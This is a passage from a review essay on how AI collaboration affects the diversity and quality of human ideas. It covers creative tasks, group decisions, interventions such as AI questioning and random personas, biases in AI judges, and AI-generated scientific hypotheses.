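Individual players scored about as well in mixed groups as in all-human groups (p = 0.39), and the mixed groups did better as a whole. The safer conclusion is that the AI's hints did people no harm, which is still good evidence against the idea that AI must hold people back.

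However, the game left out most of the ways an AI can crowd people out of a conversation. Everyone had ten guesses, so nobody could stay silent or lose their turn to a talkative partner. Players also didn't know that some of the hints came from an AI, so they had no reason to leave the work to it.

A richer task gave similar results. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Shiiku (2025) in which networks of people, AI agents or both rewrote short stories over many rounds. The AI agents began with better stories than people, but their stories became less varied over time. Mixed networks started lower and gradually improved, ending with a balance of quality and variety.

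### Human pairs, mixed pairs and AI pairs

Two recent comparisons seem to disagree about whether people or AI make better creative partners. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* finds that people's own responses were less creative when they worked with GPT-4o than with another person. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that pairs of GPT-4 agents easily beat pairs of people.

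| | *Creative or Uncreative Partner* | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 68 of two people, 72 of a person and GPT-4o | 102 of two people, 200 of two GPT-4 agents |
| Tasks | Unusual uses for objects; short stories | Improving cafeteria food; dealing with disruptive staff parties; saving water |
| Way of working | Partners alternated who responded first | People chatted freely; AI agents revised until one of them gave 10 out of 10 |
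| Length | The AI wrote more | 50–100 words for everyone |
| Result | AI partners did not make ideas more original or varied | AI pairs were more creative and novel on all three tasks |

These results are compatible because one experiment examined how working with an AI affects a person's ideas, and the other examined what AI agents produce without people. A person may well become less creative with an AI partner even if two AIs would have done better than either of them. Luan and colleagues report no mixed pairs, so their results can't show whether a person would have improved the AI's work or hindered it.

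The way of working also gave the AI pairs an advantage. In one version, a GPT-4 agent wrote a solution, another criticised it and gave it a mark for creativity, and they repeated this until the mark was 10, usually after about four exchanges. The human pairs, recruited through a British university in December 2023, could revise as much as they liked, but they had no target mark and could stop once both were satisfied. Revision mattered on the water-saving task, where a single unrevised GPT-4 answer was no more creative than the human pairs' solutions. On the other two tasks, even the unrevised answer was more creative than the human pairs' solutions, so extra revision can't fully explain the AI pairs' advantage.

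Scoring is another likely source of disagreement. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* attributes the apparent advantage of AI partners mainly to wordiness, since longer answers can look more creative. Luan and colleagues set a word limit, which largely removes this problem and makes the AI pairs' lead more convincing. But their three trained raters scored each solution on its own, so two hundred GPT-4 pairs could each produce a solution that looks novel even if many of the solutions resemble one another, like the identically named toys that ChatGPT users invented.

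The tasks may matter too. An idea for saving water has to be both practical and original, and a model can draw on training data about plumbing and public campaigns. Listing odd uses for a fork benefits from unusual personal associations, which a partner with different experiences can prompt. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes another experiment in which human pairs did better at this kind of open-ended idea generation than people using ChatGPT or Google. But nobody has tested every kind of pair on both sets of tasks with the same model and raters, so this explanation is a guess.

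### When each member knows something different

In creative tasks, it is hard to tell whose knowledge went into the result. The hidden profile, a task psychologists use, makes this easier to trace. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the best option becomes clear only when the members combine their facts.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, asked teams of German-speaking students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each person saw only three good and three bad points for Gamma, and four good and two bad for each rival.

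Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that had all the facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts.

| | People only | AI with all the facts | AI with a third member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Private facts that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
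| Accepted the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

The fully informed AI, Alex, more than doubled the share of correct decisions, but this doesn't show that it helped people pool their knowledge. Alex already had every fact that the members held privately, and the researchers had told it how to weigh them. It recommended Gamma, the correct option, so a team could have been right just by taking its advice. On this reading, people made the result worse than the AI's own answer. More private facts came up, but members could have read them from Alex's list without contributing anything they had memorised.

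The partly informed AI is more like a real colleague, who also knows only some of the facts. It recommended the wrong candidate, so teams were right to be sceptical. Yet they spent 1.7 to 2.8 times as long on Alex's private facts as on those of either person, and did no better than teams without AI. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member*, a summary for businesses, explains this by saying that people trust an AI's information only if they can check it against what they know. That would make an AI least persuasive when it has something new to contribute. But scepticism alone can't explain the failures, because human teams without an AI did equally badly. Of the 15 teams without a fully informed AI that chose Gamma, 14 included someone who had preferred Gamma from the start.

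### Facilitators that don't know the answer

An AI without any of the facts can't substitute its knowledge for the group's. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a similar task, choosing the best of three candidates for a faculty job. A GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It sent a message only when another GPT-5 model judged that one would help. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately.

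All three members chose the best candidate in 33% of groups without AI and in 57% of groups with either kind of AI facilitator. People sent about as many messages with a facilitator as without one, and shared the talking about as evenly.

It is less clear that the groups succeeded by using more of their members' knowledge. Each group had six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without AI mentioned 1.7 of them on average, those with private facilitation 1.9, and those with a shared facilitator 2.3. Only the increase with the shared facilitator was significant, and that was in a one-sided test. Yet groups made 26 correct decisions out of 46 with each kind of facilitation.

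Greater agreement may explain part of the improvement. A decision counted as correct only if all three people voted for the right candidate, and groups with AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. In some groups, two members may already have been right, and the facilitator may only have helped them persuade the third. Such help is useful in a real meeting, but it doesn't uncover knowledge that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

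People can also share more information without making better decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator with no information about the cities got the least active members to participate more, and groups shared more facts. Neither the GPT-4o facilitator nor a human one clearly improved the groups' decisions.

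The task may have made it harder for a facilitator to help, because everyone's own information favoured the same wrong city and the groups probably began in agreement. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, members' information pointed to different candidates, which gave them a reason to share what they knew. The GPT-4o facilitator also posted every 90 seconds, whether or not the group needed it. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

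An AI can harm a group's decisions even by getting people to share information. In a master's thesis from Taiwan, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) studied groups of three people and one AI on the messaging app LINE. Depending on the group, the AI asked questions to draw out private information, combined what people had said, did both, or stayed silent. Groups with the silent AI made the most accurate decisions, and their members felt most in control of those decisions.

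The questions led people to disclose more of their private information, but nobody then put it together, and Hsu attributes the worse decisions to mental overload. An AI that only combined information made the collaboration more pleasant but did not get people to reveal enough. An AI that both asked questions and combined information did better than the two separate effects would suggest, though still no better than a silent AI. Every group included an AI, so the thesis doesn't show whether a silent AI is better than none.

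A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that an AI has brought out what people know, and a lively exchange of facts doesn't reliably indicate a good decision. Researchers could test directly whether a member's knowledge affects the decision by changing that member's private facts so that a different candidate becomes the best, then checking whether the group's choice changes too.

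## Experiments that change the division of work between people and AI

Most of the experiments so far compare people who have AI with people who don't. An organisation that already uses AI has to decide instead who proposes ideas, who develops them and who makes the final changes. Some researchers have therefore kept the AI and varied how the work is divided. If the same model narrows people's ideas in one arrangement but not in another, people can prevent crowding out without giving up the AI.

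### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

Maier and colleagues asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. One group had no AI, and four groups used GPT-4.1 in different ways.

In the model-led mode, a person wrote an idea of up to ten words, the model rewrote it to make it more original and useful, and the person could edit the result. In the human-led suggestion mode, the model offered three alternatives to the person's idea and later three ways to develop it, but the person did the writing. In the human-led question mode, the model supplied facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields, then asked questions about the idea the person had picked. The plain chatbot had no special instructions, and people could use it as they liked, including by copying its answer.

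The question mode may have been less human-led than its name implies. One of its steps produced three alternative ideas, which the paper credits to the participants in one passage and to the model in another.

In a second experiment, 640 people had to come up with a product that British students could buy for less than £40. This experiment added a stepwise model-led mode, in which people chose among the model's proposals at two stages. The table gives the results of both experiments in standard deviations, with quality relative to people without AI and diversity relative to people whose ideas the model rewrote in one go. The diversity figures for the plain chatbot and the stepwise mode come from subtracting one reported difference from another.

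| | Quality: car parts | Quality: products | Diversity: car parts | Diversity: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mode | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Suggestion mode | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| Model-led, one rewrite | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-led, stepwise | – | 0.39 | – | 0.25 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Maier and colleagues predicted that every kind of help would improve quality, but only the question mode and the model-led modes did. They also predicted that both human-led modes would produce more varied ideas than a single rewrite or the plain chatbot. The question mode produced more varied ideas than the single rewrite in both experiments, and the suggestion mode did so only for products, but neither did better than the plain chatbot.

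The plain chatbot in fact produced more varied ideas than the suggestion mode in the first experiment and the question mode in the second, by nearly half a standard deviation each time. The tests were one-sided, so they could only detect differences in the predicted direction. But the plain chatbot isn't much of a remedy, because its users' ideas were no better than those of people without AI. Maier and colleagues also suspect that some of its users strayed from the task, which could have made their ideas more varied.

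The question mode is therefore the best candidate for getting better ideas without narrowing the pool. In the first experiment, ideas from the question mode were somewhat more varied than those of people without AI (0.379 against 0.343), while the rewritten ideas were less varied (0.309). Maier and colleagues also read 20 conversations from each mode. In the model-led mode, 90% of people simply accepted the rewrite, while 60% of those in the question mode developed their ideas substantially. One person who had proposed using car cameras for video calls turned the idea into a security system after the model mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared.

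People in the question mode rated their mental workload at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 in the model-led mode, but they kept more of the sense of ownership that people lose when the AI rewrites their ideas.

### Paying people to be different

People may also contribute more if they have a reason to. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Some participants competed for bonuses given to the most original work, and others earned a bonus if their work met a standard of technical quality.

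Among people who wrote with AI, those who competed on originality produced more varied texts, but the difference was significant only for the pitches. Their texts still varied less than those of people writing alone. They continued to use the AI but kept less of its text word for word. In the story task they also spent up to 50% longer on their prompts, but this added little variety, so most of the gain seems to have come from their own editing.

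The AI's complete drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". Most people asked for at least one complete draft, then edited it or asked for changes. Their final texts varied much more than the drafts. People with more experience of AI relied on it more and wrote more similar texts, so practice alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

The effect of the originality bonus suggests that some people keep the AI's text to save effort, not because they are fixated on it. However, only a few people could win this bonus, while everyone could earn the quality bonus, so competition may also have contributed to the effect. The more original texts were also slightly weaker technically.

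### Two assistants with different roles

One assistant may steer many writers towards the same points, and a second assistant with a different role could offset this. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write an argumentative and a creative essay in about five minutes each. Some wrote without AI, and others received comments on their drafts from either ChatGPT or Claude, with each comment limited to 50 words.

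A third group had both assistants. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one focused on imagination and voice and the other on structure and craft.

A language model then reduced each essay to three to five key points, and Kumar and colleagues measured how similar the points on each topic were. Writing style affects this measure less because the same model worded all the points. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than without AI (p = 0.033), while two assistants made no clear difference (p = 0.95).

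But the case for a second assistant rests on the difference between the groups with two assistants and one, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The second assistant also brought another company's model, a division of roles and more feedback, so the groups differed in several ways at once. One model playing both roles might work just as well. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced usable essays, which makes the result more susceptible to chance.

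Essays improved by about the same amount with one assistant as with two, according to ratings by GPT-5.2, which was also one of the assistants. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants. One person complained that suggestions popping up from both made it harder to focus.

A separate mathematics experiment tested what people could do once AI help was removed. Its 315 participants worked on two practice problems and then tried two similar ones unaided. The AI characters during practice were a tutor who gave hints and two fellow students, one prone to arithmetic mistakes and the other to conceptual ones.

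| Help during practice | Correct answers afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Two fallible students | 48% |
| Tutor | 59% |
| Tutor and both students | 65% |

The tutor clearly helped, but adding the students to the tutor made no significant difference (p = 0.31). The experiment had about half the participants Kumar and colleagues planned for, and they used simpler tests because their planned analysis failed. People without AI also got no feedback or five-minute lesson. The gain therefore shows that a lesson from an AI tutor is better than no lesson, and it doesn't conflict with the lower scores after AI help in the fractions experiments.

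### Varied starting points for the model

Researchers can also change what a single model starts from, rather than add an assistant. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ideas with 200 that business students had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The task was to invent a product for college students that would sell for $50 or less. Diversity is again one minus the average similarity. The last column below shows how much of the diversity gap between GPT-4o and the students each method closed.

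| Source of the ideas | Diversity | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 | – |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 | 83% |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had named | 0.739 | 64% |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 | 60% |
| GPT-4o told to draft ideas, then vary them | 0.698 | 20% |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 | 7% |
| GPT-4o with the basic prompt | 0.679 | 0% |
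| GPT-4o told twice to make its ideas bolder | 0.575 | Gap widened |
| GPT-4o giving one idea in each separate session | 0.452 | Gap widened |

A persona might be a nursing student who works night shifts, and a constraint might be that the product must fold flat into an envelope. These gave the model a different problem each time, whereas a sonnet has nothing to do with student products. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept making the same kinds of changes, such as adding a scent.

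The result for separate sessions helps explain why AI users' ideas overlap. When a model writes a long list, it can avoid repeating what is already there. In a new session it tends to return to the same likely answers, as it would if a hundred people each asked it the same question once. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites work by Deng, Brucks and Toubia on a related problem, which is that separate samples from a model all draw on the same knowledge, while different people know different things. A persona or a constraint partly makes up for this by directing each session to a different part of that knowledge.

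Choosing the problem also seems to be a valuable job for a person, but nobody in this experiment worked that way. Terwiesch and colleagues took 100 of the old student ideas, had the model generate ten other solutions to the problem each idea addressed, and picked one of the ten at random. This shows that problems chosen by people can keep a model's ideas varied, but not that people would choose equally varied problems after months of seeing what the AI does well.

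Random personas worked at least as well as the students' problems, so variety doesn't have to come from people. A company could use such personas to restore collective diversity while its employees contributed nothing. That would reverse homogenization, but the crowding out would be complete. Someone still has to judge which variations are relevant. When Terwiesch and colleagues tried eccentric personas, including Martians, the ideas moved away from the students' ideas but formed new clusters.

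It is also unclear whether the more varied ideas were good. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how likely people were to buy the products, and GPT-4's ordinary ideas scored higher than the students' ideas. They did not measure this for the ideas from personas or constraints. The student ideas least like anything the AI had suggested appealed less to buyers than the other student ideas did. Some of the variety that AI removes may therefore have little commercial value.

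Another method is to pool ideas from several companies' models. A pool of 100 ideas, 25 from each of four models, had a diversity of 0.763, which was not significantly below the students' 0.773. Of the 4,950 pairs in such a pool, 1,200 come from the same model and 3,750 from different models. The average similarity within the four models was about 0.265, so the similarity s between ideas from different models follows from

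0.237 = (1,200/4,950) × 0.265 + (3,750/4,950) × s

This gives s ≈ 0.228, almost exactly the similarity between two students' ideas (0.227). Wenger and Kenett found far more overlap between companies' models, perhaps because the most obvious responses were enough for their tasks, whereas a model that has to list many products runs out of obvious ones. Pooling was hardly better than the most varied single model, which scored 0.756. Its main advantage is that it protects against choosing a poor model, such as o3-mini, which scored 0.495 and kept proposing desk organisers.

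*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds that changing the prompt, without changing the model, can make the structure of students' essays more varied instead of less.

*Seeing the Hivemind* describes a tool that leaves more of the choice to the user. It generates 12 answers to a prompt, shows on a map where they cluster, and lets the user move a slider to get text further from the cluster. In computer tests this raised diversity by 85–167%, although the text became less relevant to the prompt at high settings. Only 16 people tried the tool, so there is little evidence of how it would affect users' own writing.

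### One person in an AI writing chain

Naming a problem is one of several jobs that a person can do in a mostly automated process. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four such jobs. Each story began with a plan and a draft, then went through two rounds of review and revision. People did every job for some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo did every job for others. For the remaining stories, people did one job and the AI did the rest. In total, 333 people contributed to the stories, and another 227 rated the stories' creativity.

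All-AI stories scored higher for creativity than all-human ones (5.10 versus 4.35 out of 7) but much lower for diversity (0.19 versus 0.53). Two AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced stories about a researcher who treated a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

| Human role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 |
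| Planning | 0.358 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

Stories gained about the same variety at first whether people planned or drafted them, but the AI's revisions then removed roughly a tenth of it from the stories people had planned and a fifth from those they had drafted. The AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated, which changes the wording but not the plot. A plan is mostly plot, so more of it survives revision than of a draft. People who wrote the draft had also started from an AI's plan, which may have limited how much their stories could differ.

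Reviewers hardly affected variety, because whoever revised the story could ignore their comments and usually did. Yet reviewers felt they had contributed as much creatively as people in the other roles. So if an organisation asks its staff whether they still have a say, people with almost no influence on the result could answer yes.

Human revision added the most variety, partly because no AI came afterwards to undo the changes. It also had an advantage in the comparison, because each of these chains had two human revisers, while each planned chain had only one human planner. Revision may also have reduced creativity. The final stories scored 4.54, close to the all-human level, although the difference from the all-AI stories was not significant. With only about two dozen chains per arrangement, the experiment could easily miss a real loss, so the finding that human planning kept creativity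 at the AI's level is also tentative.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a low temperature with a fixed random seed, which probably made its stories more alike. More randomness or random personas made the all-AI stories more varied, but still less varied than the all-human stories. The stories planned by people also fell between the all-AI and all-human stories in variety, so it is unclear whether a human plan adds more variety than a good set of personas.

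### Agents on a live platform

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the researchers chose the tasks. Lai and colleagues instead observed Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. People set up the agents, give them material and adjust them over time. Across 30,076 regularly active agents, posts tended to become more repetitive over the weeks, but a minority of agents kept writing varied and distinctive posts.

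Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners of AI agents and surveyed 53. Of the owners whose agents posted more varied material than the median agent, 69% judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 39% of the other owners. Their most recent change was also more likely to be to the agent's settings, tools or sources of information (39% against 6%). It was not clear that they adjusted their agents more often, so what owners supplied seems to have mattered more than how often they stepped in.

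One owner set up an agent to discuss affordable food, noticed that it kept replying to the same kind of post, and added finance to its topics. Another gave their agent material on theology and slug biology, and advised others to "Feed it something that is not about AI".

These are correlations. Lai and colleagues chose whom to interview by how novel their agents' posts were, and told some of them that their agents had stood out, which could have led those people to emphasise novelty. An agent with a narrow job will repeat itself whoever runs it, and people who give agents narrow jobs may care less about originality. The agents also ran on different models. In communities with more novel agents, everyone else's posts were slightly more varied, but a lively topic could have caused both.

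### Comparing the interventions

The effects below come from different tasks and scales, so comparing their sizes gives only a rough idea of which changes work best. For the writing chain, each share is a fraction of the gap between the all-human and all-AI averages.

| Change | Cost | Effect on variety | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI asks questions instead of rewriting | More mental effort | 0.4–0.8 standard deviations | Fairly strong: two experiments, 1,126 people |
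| Bonus for originality | Prize money, slightly weaker technique | Clear for pitches, uncertain for stories | Moderate: two experiments, 600 people |
| Two assistants with different roles | A second model, more distraction | Close to the level without AI | Weak: no significant gain over one assistant |
| Random personas or constraints | Almost none | 60–83% of the gap | Moderate: one task, quality unknown |
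| Person names the problem | A little of one person's time | 64% of the gap | Moderate: reused old ideas |
| Person plans the story | One person's planning | About half the gap | Moderate: 24 chains, one old model |
| People revise the story | Two people's editing, perhaps less creativity | About three fifths of the gap | Moderate: 22 complete chains, one old model |
| Tool that shows typical answers | Extra computing | Large in computer tests | Weak: 16 users |
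| Distinctive material for a live agent | Continuing attention | Unknown | Weak: correlation only |

Personas and constraints are the obvious things to try first when the only aim is a wider range of ideas, because they take almost no effort to set up. To keep people contributing, it is better to have the AI ask questions and to let people set the problem or the plan, perhaps after thinking alone. These approaches could be combined, for example by giving each of several planners a different constraint. The most useful next experiment would compare human plans, persona-based plans and a combination of the two on the same task, using a current model and rating quality as well as variety.

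## Research ideas developed by scientists with AI

AI can reduce the human contribution to research when people come up with ideas and when they decide which ones are worth months of work. Two studies from 2026 examine both steps, one with students and the other with working scientists.

### Student teams with and without AI

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied 35 teams of undergraduate and graduate students. Each team wrote a one-page research proposal on an assigned problem in machine learning or language processing, such as how to detect whether a model's training data included a given text. Eighteen teams worked with AI and 17 without. Every team submitted a revised version a week later, for a total of 70 proposals. Survey records match 19 people to the AI teams and 31 to the others, so many of the AI teams were probably one person with a chatbot.

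Human reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. Proposals from AI teams scored 0.04 points higher for overall quality, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. In standard deviations, that interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the one at Procter & Gamble. More seriously, only one of the 20 research problems went to both kinds of team, so nearly all of the comparison is between teams working on different problems. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as an effect of AI alone.

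Revision had a clearer effect, raising overall quality by 0.18 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.30). This comparison is also sounder because each team kept the same problem. AI teams improved from 3.39 to 3.52 and all-human teams from 3.29 to 3.53. One might expect the AI teams' smaller gain if AI users had settled for the first output, but the difference in gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

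Chen and colleagues did not trace whose ideas ended up in the proposals, so the similar scores don't show how much the people in each kind of team contributed.

The study tested whether a proposal's methods reveal how it was made by having language models, not people, guess. GPT-4.1 guessed without any examples. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, was first trained on pairs of method descriptions that GPT-4.1 had written for 1,000 published papers. One description in each pair drew on the paper's own approach, and the other on the research question alone. The best guesses were right for 67% of the proposals, compared with 51% for always answering "AI". Methods from the two kinds of team evidently overlap a good deal. An experienced reviewer might do better or worse than these models.

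### How an AI judge can favour AI-assisted work

Chen and colleagues also had four models score the proposals on the same criteria as the human reviewers. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human panel's average scores, with a typical error of 0.48 points, while individual reviewers differed from that average by 0.57. But GPT-4.1 rated the AI teams' work more highly than people did.

| AI teams' score minus all-human teams' score | Human reviewers | GPT-4.1 |
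|---|---|---|
| Average of all six ratings | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Overall quality | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Novelty | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Broad applicability | −0.16 | 0.35 |

The gap of 0.13 is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the test treats a team's original and revised proposals as independent. If the two versions scored about the same, the effective sample is 35 teams and p rises to about 0.14. The teams also worked on different problems, so the gap may only reflect that GPT-4.1 rated the AI teams' problems as more widely applicable. The preference is plausible, but this study alone doesn't establish it.

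A simple model shows how such a preference could arise. Suppose an AI judge gives each proposal the score

score = q + b × f + e

where q is the quality that experts would see, f is how typical the proposal is of AI output, b is the weight the judge gives to that, and e is random error. A language model learns from its training which phrases and approaches usually go together, and text that fits those patterns may score better for that reason. Two proposals of equal quality then differ in score by b times their difference in f. Human reviewers have biases as well, but theirs come from different experience.

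The judge can still agree with people most of the time, because quality varies widely between proposals and b × f adds only a small amount. High overall agreement therefore doesn't rule out the bias. The large gap on broad applicability may have a more specific cause. It is easy to claim that a method will generalise, and a specialist is more likely than a model to identify why it won't.

Even a modest bias matters when only the best proposals are selected. The average gap in GPT-4.1's scores was about half a standard deviation. If a funder received equal numbers of AI-assisted and unassisted proposals, with the same range of quality, and let a judge with this bias pick the top tenth, about 71% of the winners would be AI-assisted, assuming scores follow a bell curve. People working without AI would lose influence even though they submitted as many ideas of the same quality.

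*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps when models rated the novelty of hypotheses on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and those of the papers' authors 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Experts didn't rate both sets, so the AI hypotheses could have been more novel. Familiarity doesn't explain this result well, because a familiar idea should seem less novel. The models may instead have given higher scores to wording that advertises novelty.

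AI judges also agreed poorly with experts about which AI hypotheses were good. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' ratings, so they accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The experts gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated almost everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged the models to use extreme scores, the ratings spread out only slightly.

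Training on experts' choices helped. In 69% of pairs, a version of Qwen3-14B trained this way picked the hypothesis that a biologist had rated more novel. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 61% of cases in which two conference reviewers prefer the same paper. But the reviewers judged whole papers, and the 61% measures agreement between different people, so the model's task was different and perhaps easier.

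### Hypotheses from scientists' own papers

For their main survey, Bao and colleagues started from 121,640 preprints (papers shared before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They chose preprint sites whose texts rarely appear in AI training data, so that models could not just recall the authors' hypotheses. One model extracted the puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. A filter then discarded any puzzle or background too similar to those hypotheses.

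Next, 26 models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each author rated five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ in meaning, on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers.

Seven of the 26 models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, while the other 19 answer directly. Hypotheses from the direct-answer models were the most alike, while those from the reasoning models did not differ significantly in variety from the authors' own. Bao and colleagues found that model size alone did not explain this difference, and suggest that reasoning lets a model consider several perspectives before settling on one.

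This is the best evidence so far that newer kinds of model can avoid homogenization, and it makes the older experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o a less certain guide. But each paper has only one set of authors, so the survey can't show whether a hundred scientists with the same puzzle would differ more than a hundred answers from one reasoning model. Reasoning models can also repeat themselves, as o3-mini did when it kept proposing desk organisers to Terwiesch and colleagues.

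### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Without being asked, all 26 models proposed substantive null hypotheses significantly less often than authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. A substantive null hypothesis predicts that an effect people expect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does not improve memory. It differs from the routine null hypothesis of a statistical test, which researchers usually set up in the hope of rejecting it. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed a substantive null, no model did.

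Giving the models a paper's full introduction or access to web search did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suspect the cause is the "file drawer" problem, in which studies that found nothing go unpublished, so models rarely encounter them. Training models to please users could also contribute, but base models, which haven't had that training, did not consistently propose more nulls.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the authors wrote their papers after doing the research. A team that found no effect may have turned that result into its hypothesis, which a model that sees only the puzzle can't do. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors had preliminary results and experience that no prompt can supply.

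The absolute numbers are also small, at about eight papers in a thousand. A null hypothesis can still be more valuable than its frequency suggests, since it can stop other researchers from spending years on something that doesn't work. Semantic similarity is a poor way to detect a loss of null hypotheses, because "A affects B" and "A does not affect B" share nearly all their words and usually have similar embeddings. A pool of ideas could therefore lose most of its null hypotheses without a drop in measured diversity.

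Bao and colleagues doubt that telling models to say "no" more often would help, because encouraging AI judges to use extreme scores had little effect. But rating an idea is a different task from proposing one. A scientist who wants a null hypothesis can ask for one directly, and the useful test would be whether the answers are good.

### Which AI ideas scientists would pursue

Scientists preferred AI hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues compared each author's five ratings with one another, so that generous and harsh raters wouldn't distort the result. With the other ratings held constant, willingness to pursue an idea rose by 1.28 points per unit of cosine similarity to the author's hypotheses. Similar ideas also seemed more probable and more feasible, which raised willingness further, and less novel, which lowered it. Adding these indirect effects gives

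1.28 + (0.31 × 3.42) + (0.13 × 2.29) − (0.12 × 3.15) ≈ 2.26

In each bracket, the first number is how much a rating affects willingness and the second is how much similarity affects that rating. Two ideas for the same paper might differ by 0.1 in similarity, which corresponds to about 0.23 points on a nine-point scale, a real but modest preference.

It may also be less irrational than it sounds. These scientists had just finished studying their own hypotheses and had often found supporting evidence, so they had good reason to think a similar idea probable and feasible. They also had the equipment and data to test it. Bao and colleagues can't separate the effect of this knowledge from that of simply liking one's own ideas.

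The scientists worked out their own ideas first and then judged the AI's suggestions by them, which is nearly the reverse of anchoring on the AI. People in the timing experiments did much the same when they thought alone before consulting GPT-4. The scientists' own ideas kept their influence, but the AI had less chance to broaden their work.

Scientists also gave a hypothesis's probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. If most scientists choose the safe suggestions, a field could end up with a narrow range of ideas even when a model offers a wide range. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, even though they rated the ideas' quality no lower. Everyone knew the hypotheses came from AI, so some of this reluctance may have been a reaction to the source.

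### The wider literature

To see whether published science shows similar patterns, Bao and colleagues analysed the abstracts of 38.9 million medical and social-science papers from 2010 to 2025. They used a classifier to find statements of no effect, no relationship or no difference. The share of abstracts with such a statement had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It fell more sharply in medicine, where more research uses or studies AI.

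They also converted each paper into an embedding and measured how far each field's papers were from that field's average. In medicine, this spread grew briefly after 2022 and then shrank. Both fields' averages moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before.

The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't establish one. The analysis doesn't compare scientists who used language models with those who didn't, and other things changed in the same years, such as the rise and fall in medical research on COVID-19. Bao and colleagues tested one alternative explanation by having a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The share of null statements stayed the same, so polishing alone is unlikely to have removed them. AI could also have led researchers towards large datasets, where tests are more likely to find significant effects.

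### Newer models

The 26 models came from eight providers and included the GPT, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok families, but none of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered once, without the back-and-forth a scientist would normally have with it. The judges in the two studies, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes work by the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and by a research model the company uses internally.

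More capable models could change the results in either direction. Models that reason for longer may produce more varied hypotheses, but if the lack of nulls comes from gaps in the published record, more reasoning may not fill those gaps. With stronger models, AI agents could also do most of a project, and people could then dispute how much of it was human work.

### The disputed enzyme system

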